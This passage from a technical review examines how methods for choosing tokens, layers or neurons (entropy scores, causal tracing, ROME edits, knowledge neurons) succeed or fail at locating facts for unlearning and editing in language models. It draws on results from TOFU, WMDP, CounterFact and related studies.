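In the top row, the reply succeeds and the publisher ranks first. The bottom row shows what happens if the model can still work out the answer, which the formula makes quite likely. Wu and Zhou mask only the question, so the earlier words of the answer stay visible, and in this answer those words include the author's full name.

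TOFU's own answers often have the same form. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", the model has already read the name by the time it reaches "Historical". Masking should most affect "Carmen", which the model would normally copy from the question. The sentence has ten words, so if each were one token, the 20% rule would select only two, and selecting a word from the name would leave less room for the genre. Wu and Zhou call masking all nouns a practical heuristic and warn that the quality of the scores depends on it. They did not measure how often the selected words are the ones that state the fact.

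### Does uncertainty mark the words that carry a fact?

Koh and colleagues, who rely on entropy alone, did make that measurement. They used a version of TOFU in which other researchers had marked the core words of each answer, and measured how often each score ranks a random core word above a random other word. Guessing would give 0.5. The best score based only on the probability of the correct word reached 0.66. Entropy beat every alternative, including software that picks out nouns or named entities, by at least 0.06. In an answer about the genre of an author called Aysha Al-Hashim, entropy was the only one of seven methods to single out the words "Love Inspired".

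Their explanation is that entropy depends on the probabilities of all the possible words, not just the correct one. If the correct word has a probability of 0.5, the entropy can range from 0.69, when one other word has the remaining half, to about 5.9, when that half is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000. But at a probability of 0.99 the range shrinks to between 0.06 and 0.16, so entropy adds little information beyond the probability itself.

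Such certainty is common after fine-tuning. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trained a model on TOFU and examined 7,211 positions in the forget set. The model gave the correct word a probability above 0.9 at 92.2% of them and above 0.99 at 77.2%. It was a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in any order, so the exact figures may not carry over to models like Llama-2.

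One defence of entropy is that only the ranking of words within a sentence matters. *SHRED* (2026) reports that words dense in information keep a lower probability than their neighbours even when the model has memorised the whole text. If "Larkmoor" has a probability of 0.99 and "of" has 0.9999, their entropies are about 0.056 and 0.001, so the name still ranks higher. Koh et al. and Wu and Zhou both rescale entropy within each example, so their methods can use such small differences.

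Entropy picks the wrong words in the invented example because the model predicts the fact more confidently than the wording. This is unusual in TOFU, where fine-tuning repeats the same sentences and the model learns both. For a real person, the training data may state one fact in hundreds of different ways. The model would then predict the fact confidently but not the wording around it, and entropy would favour the wrong words. TOFU may therefore make the entropy score look better than it would on facts about real people.

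Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ALTER*, make the opposite assumption to Koh and colleagues. They examined text from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and found that the high-entropy words were mostly connectives such as "however" and "therefore", while the low-entropy words held the technical content. Their method therefore makes the model forget the low-entropy words and protects the others. It cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 71.2% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 62.1% to 57.8%.

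Most of that success came from how Chen and colleagues set up the training, not from entropy. They train small added matrices instead of the model's own weights, with one matrix shared between topics and a separate one for each topic to be forgotten. Without the entropy step, this setup scored 25.7% on biosecurity and 55.3% on general knowledge. Wu and Zhou favour high-entropy words on the same benchmark and also report better unlearning, so it is hard to see how both methods could have found the words that carry the knowledge.

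Recomputing the score during unlearning may add to the problem. Koh and colleagues' method and TokenUnlearn both compute each word's weight from the current model. When a word starts to lose probability, its entropy rises and it gets more weight, while a word whose probability stays near 0.99 continues to get little.

### From better unlearning to the right words

Wu and Zhou tested TokenUnlearn on the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors. They added it to four existing unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and weighted gradient ascent. The weighted version multiplies each word's loss by a power of the word's current probability, so a word affects the update less as it becomes unlikely. Their retain and unlearn scores measure extraction strength, roughly the share of an answer the model can complete word for word after seeing its beginning. This share should stay high for retained authors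 and fall for forgotten ones.

| Llama-2-7B on TOFU | Retain score | Unlearn score | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.836 | 0.812 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent, all words | 0.418 | 0.163 | 0.507 |
| Gradient ascent, top 20% of words | 0.630 | 0.072 | 0.571 |
| Weighted gradient ascent, all words | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.644 |
| Weighted gradient ascent, top 20% of words | 0.679 | 0.095 | 0.665 |

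Hard selection improved both extraction scores for all four methods on all three models tested, and forget quality also improved. The gains in forgetting were smaller on WMDP, where the masked words were noun phrases in the passages to be unlearned. With weighted gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, hard selection lowered biosecurity accuracy from 38.4% to 36.5% and cybersecurity accuracy from 26.1% to 24.6%, and raised general knowledge slightly, from 53.2% to 53.8%. Soft weighting sometimes made results worse. With plain gradient ascent, biosecurity accuracy was 43.3% instead of 42.2%, and with weighted gradient ascent, general knowledge fell to 51.6%.

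The TOFU results are good evidence that training on fewer words helps, but much weaker evidence that φ finds the right ones, because weighting words can greatly improve unlearning even when the weights don't identify the core words. In the same table, going from plain to weighted gradient ascent raised the retain score from 0.418 to 0.642, six times the gain that TokenUnlearn then added. Yet Koh and colleagues found that the weights in weighted gradient ascent separate core words from the rest no better than guessing.

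Dropping any 80% of the words could also have some benefit. The forgetting loss is a sum over words, so dropping words makes it smaller relative to the term that preserves behaviour on the retain set, which could protect the retained authors. Extraction strength might also fall, because a word-for-word completion fails at the first wrong word, and suppressing any one word near the end of an answer would be enough to lower the score.

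A natural control would run the same method on a random 20% of the words, or on the names that an ordinary entity detector finds. Wu and Zhou ran neither, and their appendix contains only loss functions, the algorithm and proofs. They varied the share of words selected and found that 20% worked best. At 60%, the scores were about 0.63 and 0.13, close to those for weighted gradient ascent on all words. This shows that the number of words selected matters, but not whether it matters which words are selected. They also varied the weight of the entropy score between 10% and 60%, which made little difference to the retain score. They did not report a run with masking alone.

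Their theoretical argument doesn't fill the gap. It divides each word's gradient into a useful part, which helps the model forget, and noise, which damages other knowledge. It assumes that only a set of critical words has a useful part on average. If a method selects exactly those words, the ratio of signal to noise improves by a factor of at least

1 + (noise from the other words) / (noise from the critical words)

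For the ten-word sentence about Montenegro, with two critical words and equal noise from each word, the factor is 1 + 8/2, or 5. But the theorem assumes that the method has found the critical words. A separate proposition links those words to the masking score by assuming that masking mainly affects predictions of critical words. That assumption fails when garbling the question lowers the probability of "with". By Wu and Zhou's bound, dropping any 80% of the words reduces the noise by 80%. Only the signal depends on which words are kept, and they acknowledge that missing a critical word weakens it.

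Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning*, ran the missing comparison for a different score, integrated gradients. They used it to find the words in a model's answer that contribute most to its probability, replaced the top five and the author's name with asterisks, and fine-tuned the model on the censored answers. They repeated this with random words, words flagged by an entity detector, and words the model itself chose to redact. They tested all four methods on three models, unlearning two TOFU authors each time.

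Every selection passed their test, which required the forgotten authors' names to appear in at most 2.5% of answers to the original questions. Attribution did not clearly benefit the rest of the model either. On Llama-2-7B, the quality of answers about retained authors was 0.808 with integrated gradients and 0.803 with random words. On Qwen2.5-7B, integrated gradients scored lowest of the four, at 0.527, compared with 0.533 for random words and 0.546 for the entity detector.

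This result is weak evidence against attribution, because the test could hardly have come out differently. It counts only whether the author's name appears, and Chang and colleagues masked that name in every condition. The selections were also very similar, since the random method picked between 71% and 77% of the words that integrated gradients picked. The integrated gradients were not very accurate either. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the answer's log-probability, but their sum was off by 81 with the 32 steps used here, and still off by 34 with 128 steps. The comparison doesn't support attribution, but it also doesn't show that attribution fails to find facts such as an author's genre or birthplace.

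A stronger experiment would use the core words already marked in TOFU. A developer could run weighted gradient ascent separately on those words, on the words with the highest φ, and on an equal number of random words, then compare forget quality at the same level of model utility. If the marked words did no better than the random ones, the choice of words would matter little and no score could account for the improvement. If the marked words did much better, where the high-φ words fell between the other two sets would show how well φ locates the facts.

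A relearning test would still be necessary. Wu and Zhou say that traces of the knowledge may survive but did not test for them, and Chang and colleagues ran such a test only on image classifiers. The risk is greater for a method that leaves four-fifths of the words alone. If the method made the model avoid "Carmen" but never trained on "Historical Fiction", a little further training that restored the name might also restore the genre.

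## Causal tracing and the editing of facts

After choosing which words to unlearn, researchers must still choose which weights to change. For facts, the best-known way to look for those weights is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to argue that the MLPs in a model's middle layers store facts, and then built a method for rewriting facts there. Other researchers have since used tracing to decide where to apply unlearning.

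In that work, tracing pointed to a location and an edit there succeeded, but later experiments found that how strongly a fact traces to a layer barely predicts how well an edit to that layer will work. The tracing and editing results therefore support each other less than they seem to.

### Three runs of the same model

Tracing needs a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The experimenter runs the model on it three times. The probabilities below are invented.

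1. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90. The experimenter saves the running state of every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.10.
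3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one state with its saved clean version, for example the state of the subject's last token after layer 15. The later layers then compute as usual, and the probability rises to 0.50.

The tracing effect of that state is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, half of the 0.80 drop caused by the noise. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a grid of effects.

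Causal tracing restores parts of a model rather than removing them, so its scores can differ from those of occlusion. In the earlier example of a fact stored twice, min(1, a + b), occlusion gave each store a score of 0. Tracing starts with both stores corrupted. If the noise sets them to 0, restoring either one brings the answer back, so each scores 1. For the function ab, where the answer needs both stores, restoring only one leaves the output at 0, so each scores 0. Tracing can therefore detect duplicate stores that occlusion misses, but it can overlook stores that are only useful together, which occlusion does detect.

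The running state accumulates what each layer adds, so a high score after layer 15 shows that the information is present by then, but not which layer's weights supplied it.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction from them. The effect in the middle layers was new, and it suggested that the model looks up the fact as soon as it has read the subject's name.

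To find out what produces these states, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of the MLPs or the attention parts instead of the whole state. Restoring one MLP's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. They then restored a state while freezing the MLPs at that token at their corrupted outputs. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept theirs. Freezing the attention parts caused no such change.

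Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact equally well. Some facts did not fit the pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last token of the name. Integrated gradients gave scattered maps for the same facts and did not show the role of the last subject token or the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues count this in favour of tracing, but disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right.

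### Writing a new fact into one layer

If a middle MLP stores facts, it should be possible to write a new one into it. Meng and colleagues do this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes only the MLP's output matrix W, which contains the layer's value vectors. They use "key" more broadly than Geva and colleagues did. For them, a key is the whole pattern of activations across the layer's neurons, and a value is the layer's whole output, so W turns keys into values.

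Suppose the new fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first finds the subject's key, k\*. It runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activations at the last token of the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

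W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records which activation patterns are common in Wikipedia text, so the edit can disturb them as little as possible. The method is called rank-one because it adds multiples of a single vector, Λ, to all the value vectors in the layer.

With the new matrix, the key k\* produces exactly v\*. The output for any other key k changes by the same vector multiplied by (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). Suppose a layer has two neurons, C is the identity matrix, and k\* is (3, 4). The denominator is 25. For the key (4, −3), the numerator is 0, so the output doesn't change. For the key (3, 0), the numerator is 9, so the output changes by 9/25, or 36%, of the full amount. The edited model is therefore most likely to also place in Paris the subjects whose activation patterns resemble the Space Needle's.

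This formula works for any matrix W, whether or not W stored the old fact. Gradient descent can look for a v\* strong enough to outweigh whatever the other layers contribute about Seattle.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they compiled for the purpose. Across 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer gave 87.9% on reworded prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

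Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers. Edits at layer 18, close to the peak in the traces, carried over best to reworded prompts, and they took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts. Later editing methods kept the same basic design, including AlphaEdit and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

The match at layer 18 is between averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite at layer 6 than a fact with a weak trace there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

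Their main model was GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They used 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLPs in windows of five layers and took the largest effect on any token as the layer's score. They then edited the fact separately at nine layers between the first and the last. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, where p is the probability of the new answer:

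rewrite score = (p after editing − p before editing) / (1 − p before editing)

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, its usual setting for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Yet for many facts, causal tracing peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT normally edit. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

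Hase and colleagues then used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains. The choice of layer explained 94.7%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

This figure is weak evidence because ROME succeeds almost everywhere, so once the regression accounts for the layer, only 5.3% of the variation remains for tracing to explain. But tracing did no better with MEMIT, where more variation remained. The layer explained 67.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 67.8%.

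### Five editing tasks

Rewriting a fact differs from tracing it in several ways, so Hase and colleagues added four tasks to the original, which they call Error Injection. Some of the new tasks are closer to tracing. The researchers ran all five tasks with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five adjacent layers under a limit on how far each weight could move. The five-layer edits could match the tracing windows exactly.

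| Task | Goal of the edit | Variation explained by the layer alone, across the four methods | Largest gain from adding the tracing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Give a chosen false answer | 67.7% to 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the model gave when the subject was noisy | 6.7% to 75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less probable | 64.3% to 92.5% | 0.3 points |
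| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more probable | 38.3% to 90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Give the true answer even though the subject is noisy | 34.5% to 69.7% | 3.2 points |

Only Fact Forcing showed a noticeable link, and only with fine-tuning, where tracing added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. With ROME it added 0.3 and with MEMIT 0.9. Fact Forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing and is also meant to restore the true answer. The noise seems to explain the link, because Fact Amplification has the same goal but uses a normal prompt, and there tracing added at most 1.1 points. This is probably because tracing and Fact Forcing both repair a damaged input, and the layers where clean information repairs the damage overlap slightly with those where new weights can. The link has little practical use because real prompts don't contain such noise. Even for Fact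 Forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

Fact Erasure is the closest of the five to unlearning, and tracing added almost nothing there. This is hard to explain if tracing finds the weights that hold a fact, since knowing which weights those are should help most when the goal is to remove the fact.

The result also held on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with ten-layer tracing windows, with only the subject's last token, and for 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues also tested occlusion, which sets the MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them, and it did not predict ROME's success either. When they combined the rewrite score with scores for reworded prompts and similar subjects, facts with stronger traces scored slightly lower at most layers. All this evidence comes from short prompts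 about simple relations, and from models that are small by current standards.

### How the noise and the metric change the trace

The traces may be misleading because the noisy input is off-distribution. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The swapped prompt is an ordinary sentence with a different answer.

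On 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with swaps. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers Zhang and Nanda restored together. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because noise removes everything about the subject, while a swap keeps information such as the subject being a famous European landmark. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results false. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper peak.

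They did find signs that noise disrupts the model's workings. They gave a smaller GPT-2 model sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer, copy the right name, "Mary". On normal sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention brought back all of the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half after noise.

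The choice of metric matters too. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which subtracts the wrong answer's score from the right answer's before the model converts its scores into probabilities. With noise, the effects at the subject's last token added up to 1.74 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability. The ratio fell to 0.77 with the logit difference, so the middle tokens mattered more by that metric. Restoring ten layers together gave a peak 1.59 times as high as restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects. Meng and colleagues used noise, probability and ten-layer windows, all of which made the pattern they reported stand out more.

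Hase and colleagues also added noise to the subject and measured probability, so their regressions don't show how well traces based on swapped subjects would predict editing. These better traces might predict it, but they would give weaker support to the original claim about middle MLPs, because swapping subjects flattens the peak that the claim is based on.

### Edits through a pathway the model does not use

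Hase and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may also arise because an edit in one layer overrides what the other layers contribute, so that many layers could store a fact but only some do. They find this puzzling, because later layers should depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues had assumed that swapping them does little harm. Each paper cites 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues to support its claim about swapping.

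Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such an override could work. Each MLP in the smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the running state, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in which its activations can vary have no effect on its output. Activations along those dimensions can still differ between subjects.

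They illustrate the problem with a tiny network. For an input x, its three neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second is always off but would affect the output if it were on. Suppose the network runs on x = 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), and we replace their component along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally with the component from a run on x = 5. The sum of those two activations must rise from 1 to 5, so each rises by 2 and the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. An experimenter would think that this direction carries the value of x, but the replacement changes the output only by switching on a neuron that the network never uses.

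Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in GPT-2 XL. Changing the activations along one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that has no influence on the layer's output. Replacing the MLP's entire activation with the one from a prompt about the Colosseum had very little effect. If that layer had supplied the city, the replacement should have changed the answer.

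Makelov and colleagues then found that, in layers 20 to 35, they could closely approximate a ROME edit by changing the activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction with no influence on the output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. The edit therefore needs only activations that differ between subjects, which most layers have, and a way to affect the output, which the edit itself provides. The layer doesn't have to contain the fact, which would explain why ROME works at nearly every layer of GPT-J. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but it is a mistake to conclude from a successful edit that the layer stored the fact.

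### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions. They argue that sound explanations can fail the test of removing the part of a direction that has no influence. In the tiny network, for example, the third neuron does carry x, and copying its value from the x = 5 run gives an output of 5. But when Wu and colleagues remove the part of this neuron's direction that has no influence, they get only 1.8.

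That result depends on how the direction is scaled. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues calculate the 1.8 with the shortened version. Makelov and colleagues define their intervention for directions of length 1. Rescaled to that length, the remaining direction changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The third neuron therefore passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because the two directions are identical after the removal and rescaling, so we can't use this tiny network to tell whether the test separates good explanations from bad ones.

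Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted in this way may only produce the second fact's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. But if an optimiser can so easily find a direction that changes one answer, changing the answer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. The criticism also applies less to the analysis of ROME, because that analysis starts from ROME's own edits.

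Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out another interpretation, that a layer contains two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because they still found misleading directions in the name-copying task after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### Tests on newer models

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared ways of choosing the layer in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using a refined version of ROME. They edited each fact at every layer to find its own best one, and also looked for the single layer with the best average. The fixed layer usually came within a few points of the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, but tracing did much worse there:

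| Rewrite accuracy on WikiBio | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

The comparison gives the fixed layer an advantage, because Datta and colleagues chose it using the same facts they tested it on. But they found that a layer chosen on one dataset works well on others, so a developer can find a good layer by trying some edits in advance. Their own shortcut, a gradient score that uses both the old answer and the new one, also beat tracing. An attribution score may be more useful for editing when it accounts for the change the developer wants to make.

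Average traces sometimes match the best layers for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in a pair of models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers beyond those with strong traces. Gradient attribution and ablation agreed closely with tracing in both models, so agreement among attribution methods doesn't guarantee that they are a good guide to where edits work.

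For a version of Gemma 3 that also handles images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small advantage for editing layers chosen by tracing over editing the last three, which is a weak baseline. Choosing layers by tracing raised the edit success rate from 94.8% to 95.2% and a finer-grained generalisation score from 70.9 to 75.0, but a matching score for whether other answers stayed the same fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

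Causal tracing can identify different layers when the wording of the prompt changes. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of". The peak was at layer 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower" and at layer 20 for one describing it as "the most iconic structure". These are only a few examples, but *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related pattern in three models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. Traces peaked in earlier layers when the prompt stated a rule as a formula or a description than when it gave a particular instance of the rule. A developer who traces only one wording could pick a layer that tracing another wording would not identify.

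Researchers still use causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in Llama-3.1-8B, found a peak at layer 4, and chose to edit layers 2 to 7 of the base model.

### Inferring an edit site from a trace, and storage from an edit

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding which states carry a fact is a different problem from finding where to intervene. On this view, traces aren't wrong just because they fail to predict which edits will work. ROME does work better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as the traces suggested. But a high score at a layer is a weak reason to edit that layer, and for individual facts the evidence is strongly against choosing layers this way. An average trace over many facts may suggest layers to try, but the results for LLaDA and Dream show that its value varies from model to model, whereas trial edits directly measure how well editing a layer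 works.

A successful edit is even weaker evidence of where a fact is stored. ROME can rewrite a fact in nearly every layer of GPT-J, so if a successful edit showed storage, the model would have to store each fact separately in nearly every layer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion for behaviour in general. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location, and in their example the best edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit would count as evidence of storage only if equally strong edits elsewhere did worse. Even then, the edited layer might just be a convenient place to influence later layers.

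Unlearning requires more than overriding a fact. A model edited to answer "Paris" may still hold "Seattle" in layers the edit did not touch. Hase and colleagues' Fact Erasure task would not detect this, because they judged erasure by the model's answer probabilities. They showed that tracing doesn't help choose where to suppress an answer, but they did not run a relearning test. Erasing a fact at the layers with the strongest traces might therefore still leave less of it to recover than erasing it elsewhere.

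## Knowledge neurons and whether they store facts

Causal tracing points to a layer or a group of layers, each with thousands of MLP neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already tried to locate facts more precisely, using integrated gradients to pick out a handful of neurons for each one. They called these knowledge neurons and suggested that zeroing them could erase unwanted facts without retraining. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) still includes their method in a comparison of ways to choose which parts of a model to update.

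Changing these neurons changes how probable an answer is. Whether the neurons store the fact is much less clear, because a neuron can influence an answer without holding any information about it.

### Choosing about four neurons out of 36,864

Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, which fills in a missing word and has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored every neuron at the position of the blank. Let w̄ be a neuron's actual activation there, and P(w) the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron is set to w and the rest of the layer stays as it was. The score is

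score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the gradient of P. They approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Some high-scoring neurons may respond to the wording or grammar of the prompt. To remove these, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in about nine ways on average. For each prompt, they kept the neurons whose scores were more than a fifth of the highest. They then kept only those that passed this threshold for more than 70% of the prompts, or at least seven out of nine.

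This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, across 27,738 facts. Dai and colleagues adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation (a type of fact, such as a country's capital) until the average was between two and five, so the low average doesn't show that facts occupy few neurons. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also reported results for a fixed 70% threshold, at which one relation averaged 0.2 neurons per fact and another more than 10.

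The selected neurons differed between facts. Two facts from different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, and two from the same relation shared 1.23. When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation instead of attribution score, the averages rose to 1.92 and 2.85. So in BERT, ranking by attribution score does more than select the most active neurons.

### Suppressing, rewriting and erasing

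Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation instead lowered it by only 1.47%. These percentages are relative, so a 29.03% drop would take a probability of 0.90 to about 0.64, and the model would still give the same answer. An independent replication, *knowledge-neurons*, found similar results, with a slightly larger effect on unrelated facts.

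Dai and colleagues also tried to erase four kinds of personal information. For each kind, they took the 20 knowledge neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set those neurons' value vectors to zero.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Change | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
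| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The edit mostly damaged the target relation, which is encouraging, but "erased" overstates the effect. If the perplexity refers to the missing word, the typical probability of the right citizenship fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%. For birthplaces, it was only about 1 in 1,450 before the edit, so BERT had barely learned most of them. Dai and colleagues ran no random control in this trial. They also targeted a whole relation for everybody, while a deletion request usually concerns one person.

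"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" did include a random control in its experiment on replacing facts with false ones. The edit subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value vectors of about four knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when the same number of random neurons were edited.

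This control is weaker than it looks. The edit writes the new answer directly into the neuron's output, so it could work through any neuron that is active on the prompt and strongly affects the prediction. Many random neurons are probably almost inactive, so equally active neurons from the same layers would have been a better comparison. As with ROME, the edit can succeed whether or not the old fact was stored where the edit is made.

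A further test used text from the web. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject, with random words masked. But a neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a city would also show this difference. Questions about other countries' capitals would have been a stricter control, since a neuron specific to Ireland's capital should have low activation on them.

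### What the integral adds up to

Because it varies only one neuron, the formula reduces to the occlusion score, as in the earlier two-store example. By the chain rule, w̄P′(αw̄) is the rate at which P(αw̄) changes as α increases. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change:

score = P(w̄) − P(0)

P(w̄) is the answer's probability in the intact model, and P(0) is its probability after zeroing the neuron. If these are 0.50 and 0.38, the score is 0.12, regardless of how the probability changed in between. The score as written would therefore miss both copies of a fact stored twice.

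Dai and colleagues' software probably scales many neurons at once, most likely one layer at a time, when it computes attribution scores. Varying each neuron separately would take 36,864 × 20 runs of the model per prompt, or about 6.6 million for nine prompts. They report 13.3 seconds per fact, which would require about half a million runs a second, far more than their hardware could do. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together takes only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 runs. According to the replication's instructions, the whole dataset should take about a day on a good graphics processor, which also rules out separate runs.

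That version can miss duplicate stores of a fact when they are in different layers. If stores *a* and *b* are in the same layer, the software scales them together and each scores 0.5. If *a* is in layer 9 and *b* is in layer 10, *b* stays fully on while the software scales layer 9, so *a* scores 0. Likewise, *a* stays fully on while the software scales layer 10, so *b* also scores 0.

Scaling neurons together also means a neuron's score no longer equals the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. The scores in a layer add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, and a neuron can get credit for an effect it has only in combination with others. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the scores account for nearly all the output. But zeroing one layer out of 12 may leave much of the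 answer's probability in place, and then the scores account only for what that layer adds.

None of this shows how often the score misses real memories. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) addressed that question by planting text in known neurons.

### The same method finds grammar

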